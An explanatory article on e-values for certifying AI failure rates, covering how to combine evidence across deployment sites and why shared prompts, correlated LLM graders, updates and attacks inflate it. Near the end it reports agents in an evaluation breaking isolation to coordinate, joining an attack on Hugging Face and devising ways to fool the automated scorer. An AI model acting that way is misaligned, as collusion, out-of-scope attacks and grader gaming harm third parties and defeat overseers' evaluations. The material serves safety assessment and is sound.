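# Combining e-values across deployment sites, model versions and evidence sources

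## E-values as evidence that a failure rate is low enough

An e-value is a number, zero or larger, that measures how strongly a set of observations counts against a hypothesis. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, trace the idea back about a century to the likelihood ratio, though the name and the general theory date only from around 2020. Much of the interest in e-values comes from the fact that they stay valid when people look at the data early, extend a study because it looks promising, or merge it with somebody else's. Organisations routinely do all of this when they test AI systems. One model may run at many sites, pass through several releases, and face laboratory tests and audits as well as daily use. Each of these yields some evidence about how often the system fails, and the difficulty is combining that evidence without claiming more than it supports.

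The simplest safety claim of this kind concerns a failure rate. An operator lets a system attempt a task many times, scores each attempt (a run) as a pass or a failure, and wants to claim that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails. This limit is written θ0, so here θ0 = 0.001. The hypothesis that a statistical test tries to refute is called the null hypothesis, or null. For a safety claim, the null has to be that the failure rate is at least θ0. An operator without data then has no support for the claim, and a large e-value counts in favour of safety. If the null were instead that the system is safe enough, a short or careless test that found nothing would leave the claim standing by default.

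### The definition and the threshold of 20

An e-value for this null is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value (its average over endless repetitions of the same test) is at most 1 if the null is true. This bound must hold for every failure rate the null allows, including 0.001, 0.002 and 0.5.

Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, interpret an e-value as the outcome of a bet against the null, and Ramdas and Wang describe the bet as a contract between two parties, Forecaster and Skeptic. Forecaster maintains the null, in this case that the system's failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000 runs. Skeptic, who believes the rate is lower, pays one dollar for a payout that depends on the results of the runs. Forecaster will sign only if the payout would average no more than one dollar under the null. A payout that meets this condition is an e-value. If Skeptic turns one dollar into 20, either Skeptic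 was lucky or the null is wrong.

Markov's inequality limits how often an e-value can be large by luck. If the null is true, an e-value reaches 1/α with probability at most α. For example, if the payout reached 20 with a probability above 5%, those cases alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the expected value. The payout is never negative, so the remaining cases could not bring the expected value back down to 1, the most the definition allows under the null. If the tester rejects the null at a threshold of 20, the probability of passing an unsafe system as safe is therefore at most 5%. A stricter tester could require 100, which lowers that limit to 1%.

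### Building the e-value from passes and failures

The construction for pass/fail runs needs one choice in advance, a rate θ1 below θ0 on which to bet. The e-value starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by (1 − θ1)/(1 − θ0), which is slightly more than 1, and each failure multiplies it by θ1/θ0, which is less than 1. After n runs with k failures it stands at

E = [(1 − θ1)/(1 − θ0)]^(n − k) × [θ1/θ0]^k.

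This is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed record if the failure rate is θ1 divided by its probability if the rate is θ0. In betting terms, Skeptic bets all their capital before every run, a share 1 − θ1 on a pass and θ1 on a failure. Forecaster pays the odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly θ0.

It remains to check the expected value for every rate in the null, since the odds are fair at only one of them. Let the true failure rate be θ. A single run then multiplies the e-value, on average, by

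(1 − θ)(1 − θ1)/(1 − θ0) + θ × θ1/θ0 = 1 − (θ − θ0)(θ0 − θ1)/[θ0(1 − θ0)].

When θ = θ0, the subtracted term is zero and the average factor is exactly 1. At any higher rate, the term is positive because θ1 is less than θ0, so the average factor is below 1 and the bet loses money on average. Ramdas and Wang prove the same result for a wider class of models, in which the likelihood ratio is monotone in the observation.

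If each run fails with probability at least θ0 whatever the earlier runs showed, then each new factor has an expected value of at most 1 given those runs, and so the product of all the factors also has an expected value of at most 1. Skeptic may use earlier results to revise θ1 between runs, but must set it before seeing the next run. The failure rate may vary between runs, but then a rejection shows only that it was below θ0 during some of them.

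### How many runs it takes

The most extreme bet is θ1 = 0, that the system never fails. With θ0 = 0.001, each pass multiplies the e-value by 1/0.999, an increase of about 0.1%. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the e-value is (1/0.999)^1,000 = 2.72. Reaching 20 takes ln 20 / −ln 0.999 = 2.9957/0.0010005 = 2,994.2 runs without a failure, which rounds up to 2,995.

A single failure at any point multiplies the e-value by 0, and no later run can repair it.

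The guarantee is almost tight for a system exactly at the limit, which has a probability of 0.999^2,995, or just under 5%, of passing 2,995 runs in a row. This strictness can also keep good systems from passing. A system with a true failure rate of 0.0005, half the limit, gets through 2,995 runs without a failure only about 22% of the time. At a rate of 0.0001 it does so 74% of the time, so even a system ten times better than required has roughly a one in four chance of ending with an e-value of zero.

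A more cautious bet avoids this. The table compares three choices of θ1 against the same limit.

| Rate bet on (θ1) | E-value after 1,000 passes | Runs to reach 20 with no failure | Effect of one failure | Runs to reach 20 with one early failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 2,995 | × 0 | never |
| 0.0001 | 2.46 | 3,327 | × 0.1 | 5,885 |
| 0.0005 | 1.65 | 5,987 | × 0.5 | 7,374 |

Setting θ1 to 0.0001 instead of 0 requires 332 extra runs if nothing fails, which seems a modest addition for an e-value that a failure doesn't reduce to zero. Ramdas and Wang give the general reason for avoiding zeros. They judge an e-value by its growth rate, the expected value of its logarithm when the null is false, and this is minus infinity if the e-value then has any chance of being zero. The growth rate is highest when θ1 equals the true failure rate, so a realistic estimate of that rate makes a better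 bet than an optimistic one.

### Looking at the evidence as it comes in

Operators rarely fix the number of runs in advance and stick to it. They might check the e-value after 2,000 clean runs, find that it is 7.4, and ask for another thousand. This is legitimate if the e-value is an e-process. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, define an e-process as a running e-value whose expected value under the null is at most 1 whenever one decides to stop, provided that the decision depends only on data already seen. The pass/fail e-value is an e-process because it is a running product of factors that each have an expected value of at most 1 under the null, given the past data.

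Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a large e-value at a single look, and Ville's inequality extends that bound to all looks. Under the null, the probability that such a running product ever reaches 20, however long the runs continue, is at most 5%. An operator who bets on θ1 = 0.0005 can therefore watch the e-value rise with each pass and halve with each failure, and can stop the first time it reaches 20.

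A list of e-values doesn't guarantee this. Chugg and colleagues point out that a sequence may contain a valid e-value at every fixed time and still not be an e-process, since an analyst could pick the time at which the value happens to be largest. P-values have the same weakness in a severe form. Ramdas and Wang describe a scientist who recomputes a p-value after every new subject and stops once it falls below 0.05. With most ordinary p-values, the scientist is certain to reject a true null eventually.

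### What the number means

An unsafe system would produce an e-value of 20 or more at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a system with an e-value of 20 has a 95% probability of being safe, because that probability also depends on how plausible safety was before the test. Suppose that the failure rate is either 0 or 0.001, and that an assessor initially gives odds of 1 to 99 that it is 0. After 2,995 clean runs, the likelihood ratio of 20 multiplies those odds to about 20 to 99, which is a probability of 17%. An assessor who began at even odds would reach 95% with the same e-value.

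An e-value also does not estimate the failure rate. With the bet θ1 = 0.0005, 2,000 passes and no failures give an e-value of 2.72, and so do 3,385 passes and one failure, although the observed failure rates are zero and about 0.0003. The e-value depends on the bet, since θ1 = 0 gives 2.72 after only 1,000 passes. Chugg and colleagues consider this dependence a real limitation, though they add that p-values and Bayesian measures also vary with the analyst's choices. An e-value for a safety claim is hard to interpret without the limit, the bet and the number of runs.

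Small e-values are not, in general, evidence for the null. Chugg and colleagues illustrate this with a Skeptic who never bets anything, so the e-value stays at 1 however wrong the null may be. In the safety case, any engineer would count a single failure in 10,000 runs as favourable to a limit of one in 1,000. The bet θ1 = 0.0001 gives an e-value of about 814 on this record, but the bet θ1 = 0 gives 0, because it stakes everything on the system never failing. The single failure refutes that claim but gives no reason to think that the rate exceeds the limit.

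An e-value between 1 and 20 supports the safety claim but doesn't settle it. Ramdas and Wang offer a rough scale borrowed from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, on which values from 1 to 3.16 deserve "no more than a bare mention" and values from 10 to 31.6 are strong. They warn against using the scale for e-values that can only be zero or one fixed number, such as the e-value from the bet θ1 = 0 over 1,000 runs. That bet's e-value of 2.72 means that a system failing at exactly the limit would pass 1,000 runs in a row about 37% of the time, so the clean record is weak evidence that the rate is lower.

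### Why not merge p-values?

Researchers often want to combine studies whose individual results are weak, but p-values are hard to combine. Under the null, a p-value is at most α with probability at most α, whereas the guarantee for an e-value is a bound on its expected value. Expected values add however the studies depend on one another, so an average of e-values is also an e-value. An average of p-values is in general not a p-value, although twice the average is. P-values are also hard to combine when the result of one study affects whether the next is run. Chugg and colleagues imagine a trial on 50 patients that ends with a p-value of 0.1, which is promising enough for a manager to pay for 30 more. Fisher's method, the standard way to combine independent p-values, assumes that both batches would have gone ahead whatever the first one showed, so it is not valid here. Recomputing one p-value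 from all 80 patients fails for the same reason. The only known fix is to convert each p-value into an e-value first, which usually reduces power. This situation is common in deployment, where a second site often opens because the first one did well.

Suppose five sites each run the same system 1,000 times without a failure, and each reports an e-value of 2.72. Each e-value is far short of the threshold of 20. Multiplying them gives about 149, well above the threshold, while averaging them gives 2.72. Each method produces a valid e-value under its own assumptions about how the sites are related. What do the five reports show together, and about which sites?

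## Multiplying e-values from independent or successive streams

The product of the five sites' e-values is itself a valid e-value if the sites are independent, meaning that the results at one site do not change the probability of any result at another. Each site's runs form one stream of observations, and each stream yields one e-value. Write E1 to E5 for the five e-values, and 𝔼 for the expected value when every site fails at a rate of at least 1 in 1,000. The expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, so

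𝔼[E1 × E2 × E3 × E4 × E5] = 𝔼[E1] × 𝔼[E2] × 𝔼[E3] × 𝔼[E4] × 𝔼[E5] ≤ 1,

because none of the factors on the right exceeds 1. The threshold of 20 therefore keeps its meaning, although the null is now that all five sites are at or above the limit, and a large product does not show which of them is below it.

With the bet θ1 = 0, the product of 149 equals the e-value a single site would reach after 5,000 clean runs. The sites could have stopped much earlier, because reaching 20 takes only 2,995 clean runs across all sites, or 599 per site. Each site's own e-value would then be only 1.82, which is negligible evidence by itself.

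Multiplication also means that one stream with a very low e-value can cancel the evidence from the others. If one site records a failure under the bet θ1 = 0, the product is 0 however well the other four did. Pooling more sites makes this more likely because it adds runs, and a system with a true failure rate of 0.0001 has a 39% chance of at least one failure in 5,000 runs. The table shows the pooled e-value after 1,000 runs at each of the five sites.

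| Rate bet on at every site (θ1) | No failures | One failure at one site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 90.2 | 9.02 |
| 0.0005 | 12.2 | 6.10 |

### Streams that report in turn

Independence is a stronger assumption than the product needs. Ramdas and Wang picture a row of laboratories that report one after another, each making sure that its e-value is valid given the results so far. They call such e-values sequential: under the null, each has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier ones. For two laboratories,

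𝔼[E1 × E2] = 𝔼[E1 × 𝔼[E2 | E1]] ≤ 𝔼[E1] ≤ 1,

where 𝔼[E2 | E1] is the expected value of the second e-value once the first is known. This inner term is at most 1, and E1 is never negative, so the product cannot have a higher expected value than E1 alone. The same step with E1 × E2 in place of E1 brings in a third laboratory, and so on down the row.

Before it collects its own data, the second laboratory may use the first result in almost any way. It may revise its bet, lengthen its test, or decide not to run one, in which case it contributes a factor of 1. But it may not count the first laboratory's runs again, because their outcome is already known.

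Using earlier results to choose later e-values can make the evidence grow faster. Vovk and Wang (2022), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, simulated 500 normally distributed observations with a true mean of 0.3 and tested the null that the mean is 0. Each observation gave one e-value, a likelihood ratio that required a guess at the true mean. With enough observations, guesses updated from the earlier data did better than both a fixed wrong guess of 0.1 and random guesses between 0 and 0.5.

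The e-values need to be sequential in only one order, as Vovk and Wang noted in their earlier paper. Suppose site B chose its bet after reading site A's result. B's e-value is valid given A's, but A's may not be valid given B's, because B's e-value may depend on A's result. The product is the same in either order, so an analyst only needs to know that a valid order exists.

Some kinds of dependence are harmless even if no ordering of the streams makes each e-value valid given the earlier ones. Suppose an operator randomly divides a fixed collection of test cases among five sites. A site that receives few hard cases leaves more of them for the others, so large e-values tend not to occur together. The product is still an e-value whenever the individual e-values are no more likely to all exceed any given set of levels, one per stream, than they would be if they were independent.

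Ramdas and Wang state this result for a condition on low values, that the e-values are no more likely to be small together than independent ones. The two conditions are equivalent for two streams, but the condition on low values is not sufficient for three. For example, three e-values could take the values (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 2) with equal probability. Each has an expected value of 1, any two are independent, and all three are never 0 together. But their product is 8 a quarter of the time, so its expected value is 2.

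### Why multiplying everything can fail

When every e-value is at least 1, no valid rule for merging independent e-values can give more than their product. Vovk and Wang prove this by contradiction. To apply their argument to the five sites, suppose a rule merged five e-values of 2.72 into 200. A system exactly at the limit has a clean record at one site with probability 1/2.72, and at all five with probability 1/149. Returning 200 in that case would alone contribute 1.34 to the merged value's expected value, which by definition can be at most 1.

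Vovk and Wang call this a weak kind of dominance. With many streams, at least one e-value will probably fall below 1, and the result then no longer applies.

Ramdas and Wang also show that the product has the largest variance of all the rules for combining sequential e-values that keep the expected value under the null at exactly 1, when the e-values are independent and each has an expected value of exactly 1 under the null. For a system at the limit, the product of the five sites' e-values is 149 with a probability of 0.7% and 0 otherwise, so its variance is about 148. The average of the same five e-values has a variance of 0.34.

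A product of e-values can also have low power even when its expected value is large. In an example by Ramdas and Wang, each e-value is either 4 or 0 with equal probability when the null is false. (Under the null, 4 can occur at most a quarter of the time.) Each e-value has an expected value of 2, so the product after ten rounds has an expected value of 1,024. But that product is 4^10, or about a million, with probability 1/1,024, and it is 0 the other 99.9% of the time. With more rounds, the product is almost certain to be 0.

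The remedy is to stake only part of the capital. Staking one third each time multiplies the capital by 2 after a 4 and by 2/3 after a 0, so one of each multiplies it by 4/3. Ramdas and Wang give 4/3 as the growth per round, but that is the average multiplier, (2 + 2/3)/2. The expected logarithm of the multiplier is half of log(4/3), so the long-run growth factor is about 1.155 per round. Reaching 20 therefore takes about 21 rounds, whereas it would take 11 if the factor were 4/3.

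A safety test with the bet θ1 = 0 has the same structure, since each site reports either 2.72 or 0 after 1,000 runs. If the true failure rate is 0.0005, a site has a 61% chance of a clean record, and the best stake is about 38% of the capital. The pooled e-value then needs about 26 sites to reach 20. If each site instead bets on θ1 = 0.0005 from the start and the analyst multiplies the results, about 20 sites are enough. A partial stake keeps one site's zero from wiping out the pool, but it cannot recover the information a site loses by reducing its record to pass or fail. It seems better to bet cautiously within each site than to compensate for overly aggressive bets when merging.

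### Choosing how much to stake

In general, the analyst starts with a capital of 1 and stakes a share λk of the current capital on stream k. After K streams the merged e-value is

M = (1 − λ1 + λ1E1) × (1 − λ2 + λ2E2) × … × (1 − λK + λKEK).

Each share lies between 0 and 1. It may depend on the earlier e-values, but the analyst must set it before seeing the e-value it applies to. Each factor then has an expected value of at most 1 given the past, so the proof for the product still applies. Setting every share to 1 gives the product. The average comes from staking 1/K of the initial capital on every stream, regardless of the current capital.

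Vovk and Wang prove that this family is complete, meaning that for any rule valid for all sequential e-values, some betting rule gives a result at least as large for every possible input. An analyst who can assume only that the streams are sequential therefore has no reason to use a rule outside this family.

Independence allows a few more rules. One example by Vovk and Wang for two e-values is

½ × [E1/(1 + E1) + E2/(1 + E2)] × (1 + E1E2).

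If E1 is held fixed, averaging over E2 makes the last bracket at most 1 + E1. This cancels the first denominator and leaves E1. The second fraction needs the same argument with E1 and E2 swapped, so the rule requires e-values that are valid in both orders. The gain is not obvious in practice. For example, two sites with e-values of 2.72 each give 6.14 under this rule and 7.40 under the product.

The best stake depends on how the e-values behave when the null is false, which the analyst usually does not know. Ramdas and Wang suggest learning it from the e-values already reported. The analyst stakes nothing on the first stream. For each later stream, the analyst finds the share that would have given the highest average log growth on the earlier e-values and stakes that share, up to a cap. Ramdas and Wang suggest a default cap of one half. The stake is zero whenever the earlier e-values average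 1 or less. If the e-values are independent draws from one distribution when the null is false, and the cap is 1, the combined e-value eventually grows as fast as it would under the best fixed stake.

That guarantee holds in the long run, and five sites are too few to rely on it. With five e-values of 2.72 and a cap of one half, the first site contributes nothing and each of the other four multiplies the capital by 1.86. The result is 12.0, which is below the threshold, and a sixth such site would raise it to 22.3. The method suits a programme with dozens of sites better than one with a handful.

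An analyst can also set the stake to zero as soon as the capital reaches 20. The product of the first three sites' e-values is 20.1, so betting could end there, and failures at the last two sites would not reduce the pooled value. Under this rule, a larger early e-value can lead to a smaller final one, because it may end the betting sooner.

A more symmetric approach multiplies the e-values within every possible group of n streams and averages the products, so the result does not depend on the order of the sites. Statisticians call such averages U-statistics. With five sites and n = 3, there are ten groups, and the merged e-value is the average of ten products. Each product is valid for independent or sequential e-values, so their average is too. Setting n = 1 gives the ordinary average, and n = 5 gives the full product.

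The next table applies these rules to five sites with 1,000 runs each and the bet θ1 = 0. In the last column, one site has had a failure and reports an e-value of 0.

| Merging rule | All five sites clean | One site reports 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (n = 1) | 2.72 | 2.18 |
| Groups of two | 7.40 | 4.44 |
| Groups of three | 20.1 | 8.05 |
| Groups of four | 54.7 | 10.9 |
| Product (n = 5) | 149 | 0 |
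| Half the capital staked on each site | 22.3 | 5.98 |

Groups of four pass the threshold comfortably if no site reports 0, and still give 10.9 if one does. If two sites report 0, every group of four contains at least one of them and the result is 0. The analyst has to choose the rule before seeing the e-values, because picking the largest entry afterwards would not give a valid e-value. A weighted average of several rows is valid if the weights are set in advance. Staking half on each site is equivalent to such an average, with most of the weight on groups of two, three and four.

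### Pooling clinical trials while they run

Medical researchers have used the product to pool trials that were still in progress. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials on the same question, usually after they have finished. In *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (short for Anytime Live and Leading INterim), Ter Schure and Grünwald (2021) propose that each trial keep a running e-value and that the analyst multiply these whenever new data arrive. A trial with no relevant events yet has an e-value of 1. If one trial has an e-value of 4 and another has 5, the combined e-value is 20, as though the winnings from the first had been reinvested in the second, even if the two trials ran at the same time.

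Their calculation for CureVac's Covid-19 vaccine shows how an inconclusive trial can still contribute evidence. The null was that the vaccine prevents at most 30% of cases, and the bet was that it prevents 50%. Each case in the placebo group multiplies the e-value by 1.13, and each case in the vaccinated group multiplies it by 0.81. After 145 placebo cases and 83 vaccinated cases, the e-value was 1.84, which is weak evidence. The company's own analysis did not rule out an efficacy of 30%, and it had used up its allowance for false rejections, so a conventional test could not just continue with more data. The e-value from a second trial could still be multiplied by the 1.84, and it would need to be only 21.7 to bring the product to 40, the threshold for a 2.5% error probability.

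The first full application, ALL-IN-META-BCG-CORONA, tested whether the tuberculosis vaccine BCG also protected healthcare workers against Covid-19. The organisers bet on a hazard ratio of 0.8, meaning a 20% lower infection rate among vaccinated workers. They set the threshold at 400, which corresponds to an error probability of 0.05 × 0.05, as when a regulator asks for two successful trials at 5% each. A steering committee decided which trials to include before anyone in the discussion knew their results. The statistician saw the data but did not attend the meetings. The e-values were updated for every calendar day with an infection.

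Waves of infection made it impossible to predict which trials would produce evidence first. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pooled evidence supported a conclusion of no clinically relevant benefit by the end of 2020, before any trial had finished. That conclusion rested on interim data from two trials, one in South Africa, which had an unexpected winter wave, and one in the Netherlands, where infections rose after the summer.

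A later analysis of seven trials estimated a hazard ratio of 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.27. To build this kind of interval, an analyst tests every possible hazard ratio with its own e-value and keeps those that the tests do not reject. The interval remains valid however often the analyst updates it, but it is wider than a conventional one. It extends about 3.04 standard errors on either side of the estimate, whereas a conventional interval extends 1.96 and would run from about 0.83 to 1.16 for the same data.

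The wider interval still includes 0.8, the smallest benefit the organisers had set out to detect, while the conventional interval excludes it. The seven-trial interval alone therefore does not rule out a 20% benefit. An analyst with the full daily data could intersect the successive intervals, which may give a narrower range.

Matching the conventional width would take roughly 2.4 times as much data, because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Ter Schure and colleagues argue that the extra data needed is much smaller on average when researchers can stop at any time. Some questions will need more participants than in a conventional design, but others will be settled far sooner.

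### When earlier results decide what comes next

The interval is wider because it protects against accumulation bias, the distortion that arises when earlier results influence whether later trials take place. This bias can occur even when nobody hides or manipulates data. If a first trial finds a benefit by chance, other researchers may try to confirm it, and the eventual meta-analysis will include the chance result. But research may end after a first trial that misses a real benefit, leaving no meta-analysis to correct the error. Meta-analyses of the existing trials therefore tend to overstate benefits.

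The bias can also make a treatment look less effective than it is. If two trials of a treatment that works both find the effect, nobody sees a need for a third, but if one misses it, researchers may run more trials to resolve the disagreement. The meta-analyses that get done are then the ones that include the misleading negative result. Ter Schure and colleagues point out that this can also happen within a trial, when disappointing interim results lead the organisers to stop recruiting. Five of the seven BCG trials stopped recruitment early, and it is unclear whether weak results contributed.

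Conventional meta-analysis, like Fisher's method, is not valid when earlier results decide which trials take place. The analyst could correct for the decision rule but rarely knows it. Sequential e-values do not require knowing the rule. Under the null, no rule for starting or stopping trials can raise the expected capital above 1, provided the pool includes every result, good or bad.

The same reasoning applies when an operator opens a new site only after the last one did well. Suppose 1,000 systems all fail at exactly the limit, and each gets a second site only if it passes 1,000 runs at the first, and a third only if it passes 1,000 at the second. About 368 systems would get a second site and 135 a third. About 50 would pass all three and reach an e-value of 20.1. That is 5% of the original 1,000, consistent with the guarantee, but 37% of the 135 that got a third site. The 5% guarantee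 applies to all the systems that started, including those whose testing ended early, so an assessor who sees only systems with three sites should not expect it to hold among them.

This protection has no value when earlier results could not have influenced what came later. Ter Schure and colleagues give the example of trials testing the drug tecovirimat against mpox. After the outbreak became an international public health emergency in July 2022, researchers launched five trials under a common World Health Organization protocol, each independently of the others' results. The outbreak has since ended, two trials have concluded without finding a relevant effect, and more trials are unlikely. Conventional intervals are valid for such a closed set, and the ALL-IN method would only widen them.

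A closed programme of safety tests faces a similar choice, although the number of extra runs the e-value needs depends on whether anything fails. If an operator fixes the total number of runs in advance and tolerates no failures, an ordinary test at the 5% level needs as many clean runs as the product with θ1 = 0. If the operator decides in advance to tolerate one failure, the ordinary test needs 4,742 runs across all sites, while the e-value with θ1 = 0.0001 needs 5,885 to reach 20 after one early failure, about 24% more. The e-value lets the operator look at the results at any time and add sites later, but this helps little if the number of sites and runs is already settled.

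## How streams from the same model become dependent

Multiplying the e-values of several sites requires either independent streams or an order in which each e-value is valid given the earlier ones. Sites that run the same AI model can easily break both conditions, because they may share test prompts, an automated grader, a software supplier or an attacker. A clean record in one stream may then make failures less likely in another. For example, if a second site fails at a rate of 0.001 overall, but at a lower rate whenever the first site has a clean record, its e-value tends to be large in the same cases as the first site's, and the product is too large on average.

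### Counting the same runs more than once

In the extreme case, the second stream contains no new data. Suppose a developer runs a system 1,000 times without a failure and publishes the logs. The developer, an auditor and a regulator each compute an e-value from those logs with the bet θ1 = 0, and each reports 2.72. Anyone who treats these as three separate tests will multiply them and get about 20.1, which passes the threshold. A system with a true failure rate at the limit of 0.001 would have 1,000 clean runs, and so pass, 36.8% of the time instead of at most 5%. Even a system that fails at twice the limit would pass 13.5% of the time.

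The variance of an e-value shows how much harm double counting does. If E has an expected value of exactly 1 under the null, its variance is 𝔼[E²] − 1, so

𝔼[E²] = 1 + Var(E).

The square is therefore a valid e-value only if E never varies, in which case it carries no evidence. In the example, the variance is 1.72, so the expected value of the square is 2.72. The expected value of the cube is 7.40.

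If two e-values each have an expected value of exactly 1, the expected value of their product is 1 plus their covariance. A correlation of 0.2 between the e-values of two sites with 1,000 runs each would raise the expected product to 1.34. Partial overlap inflates the product less than full duplication. If two auditors each report 1,000 runs and 100 runs appear in both reports, the product has an expected value of 1.105 for a system at the limit. Counting the 100 shared runs only once brings the expected value back to 1.

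A second organisation can assess a claim without collecting new data. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. They worked mainly from the developer's published documents and found substantial gaps in the argument. Such a review can show that a claim is weaker than it looked, but an endorsement would not have added any test runs to the evidence.

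### The same weights and the same prompts

Two sites that run identical copies of a model can still have independent streams. Suppose the model fails at a fixed rate of 0.001 and each site draws its own inputs at random. One site's results then don't change the other's chance of a clean record, so the product of their e-values is valid. An observer who doesn't know the failure rate would learn something about site B from site A's results, but the product is still valid because an e-value's guarantee applies to each possible failure rate separately.

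Streams from identical weights become dependent when the inputs also match. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, five sites that test it on the same 1,000 prompts produce the same record five times. For a system at the limit, the product of the sites' e-values then reaches 149 with probability 36.8%, compared with 0.7% if each site draws its own prompts. Random variation in the answers weakens this effect, but repeated runs still provide no evidence about prompts outside the set.

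Switching to a different model reduces dependence less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. A site may therefore be unable to tell from a model's name whether it is testing something new.

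*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. These figures probably overstate how much the models share. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so even good forecasters who reason separately would have correlated errors on events that are hard to predict.

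### A shared automated grader

Operators often use a language model to score runs, because people can't read thousands of them. If every site uses the same grader, its blind spots affect every stream. Suppose the grader misses half of all failures. A system at the limit then shows an average of only one failure per 2,000 runs, and its chance of a clean record over 2,995 runs rises from 5% to 22%. With the bet θ1 = 0, the expected e-value after 1,000 runs is 1.65 at one site and 12.2 for the product over five sites. This happens even if the runs are independent, because each site's e-value is invalid for the true failure rate.

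A grader is especially likely to miss errors that it would make itself. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade those of other models and found that each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, most of all those from the same company.

A panel of graders is an imperfect remedy because its members tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. Three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. For example, two judges that each err on 8% of items would both err on 0.64% of items if they were independent, but on 4.8% if their errors had a correlation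 of 0.56.

Researchers summarise this loss with an effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the size of the panel and ρ is the average correlation between errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated it for models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) did so for 21 judge configurations that checked product labels for online shops.

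| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three providers | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

These correlations may arise partly because every judge is more likely to fail on hard items. Kohli grouped items by how much 100 human annotators disagreed and found that difficulty accounted for only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main dataset, depending on how finely the items were grouped, but human disagreement may be a poor measure of what is hard for models. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost always.

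The evidence on whether to mix providers is inconsistent. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier judges from the same provider (0.40) and from different ones (0.42). Mixing strong and weak models lowered the correlation more, to 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

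The effective number is not a valid basis for deciding how many e-values to multiply. It describes the variance of an average, but the validity of a product depends on how all the streams behave together. The three e-values in the earlier example are independent in pairs, so their average correlation is 0 and their effective number is 3, yet their product has an expected value of 2. These studies also don't show how often graders miss the same rare failure, because their judges' errors were common, occurring on roughly 8% to 40% of items.

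Hossain and colleagues also show that treating votes as separate observations can change a conclusion. They repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs and had ten judges vote on each pair. In one category of questions, a test that counted all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, while a test that counted each pair once found one in 52%.

### Updates, attacks and agents that communicate

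A shared software update can change the failure rate at every site on the same day. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update to security software affected 8.5 million Windows systems. Five sites that get their updates from one supplier provide only one independent test of what a bad update would do, not five. An outage can also create false passes at many sites if it ends runs early and the operator scores unfinished runs as passes.

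Attackers create dependence between sites when they copy attacks that worked elsewhere. Suppose two sites each have a 36.8% chance of completing 1,000 clean runs, and an attack that succeeds at one always spreads to the other. Both sites then have clean records 36.8% of the time, and the product of their e-values has an expected value of 2.72, the same as if one site had copied the other's data.

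AI agents can also create dependence by contacting each other. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent was supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software repository. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model.

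These agents' decisions were clearly not independent. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so one run's failure could improve another's chances. The agents also worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer, and a method that worked would have produced false passes in many runs at once.

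Counting the 700 participants as 700 separate failures would exaggerate how often an isolated agent starts such an attack. But if the agents had never found a way to communicate, counting their clean runs as separate evidence against coordinated attacks would have been just as misleading, because the whole evaluation may provide only one observation about such attacks.

The investigation itself had a shared-grader problem. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts too long for people to read in full, and about 5% of the agents involved were instances of the same model. METR reports that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, and warns that Sol's summaries may therefore be too charitable.

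### Dependence within one stream

All the merging rules assume that each stream's e-value is valid, but dependence between runs at a single site can make it invalid. Suppose a site scores every stretch of ten consecutive messages in a long conversation, moving forward one message at a time. A stretch fails if it contains a faulty message, and each message is faulty independently of the others. If stretches fail at the limit of 0.001, messages are faulty at a rate of about 0.0001. After a clean stretch, the next one can fail only if its one new message is faulty, so its chance of failure is a tenth of the limit. The probability of no failures in 2,995 stretches is then 74%, although the intended error probability is 5%.

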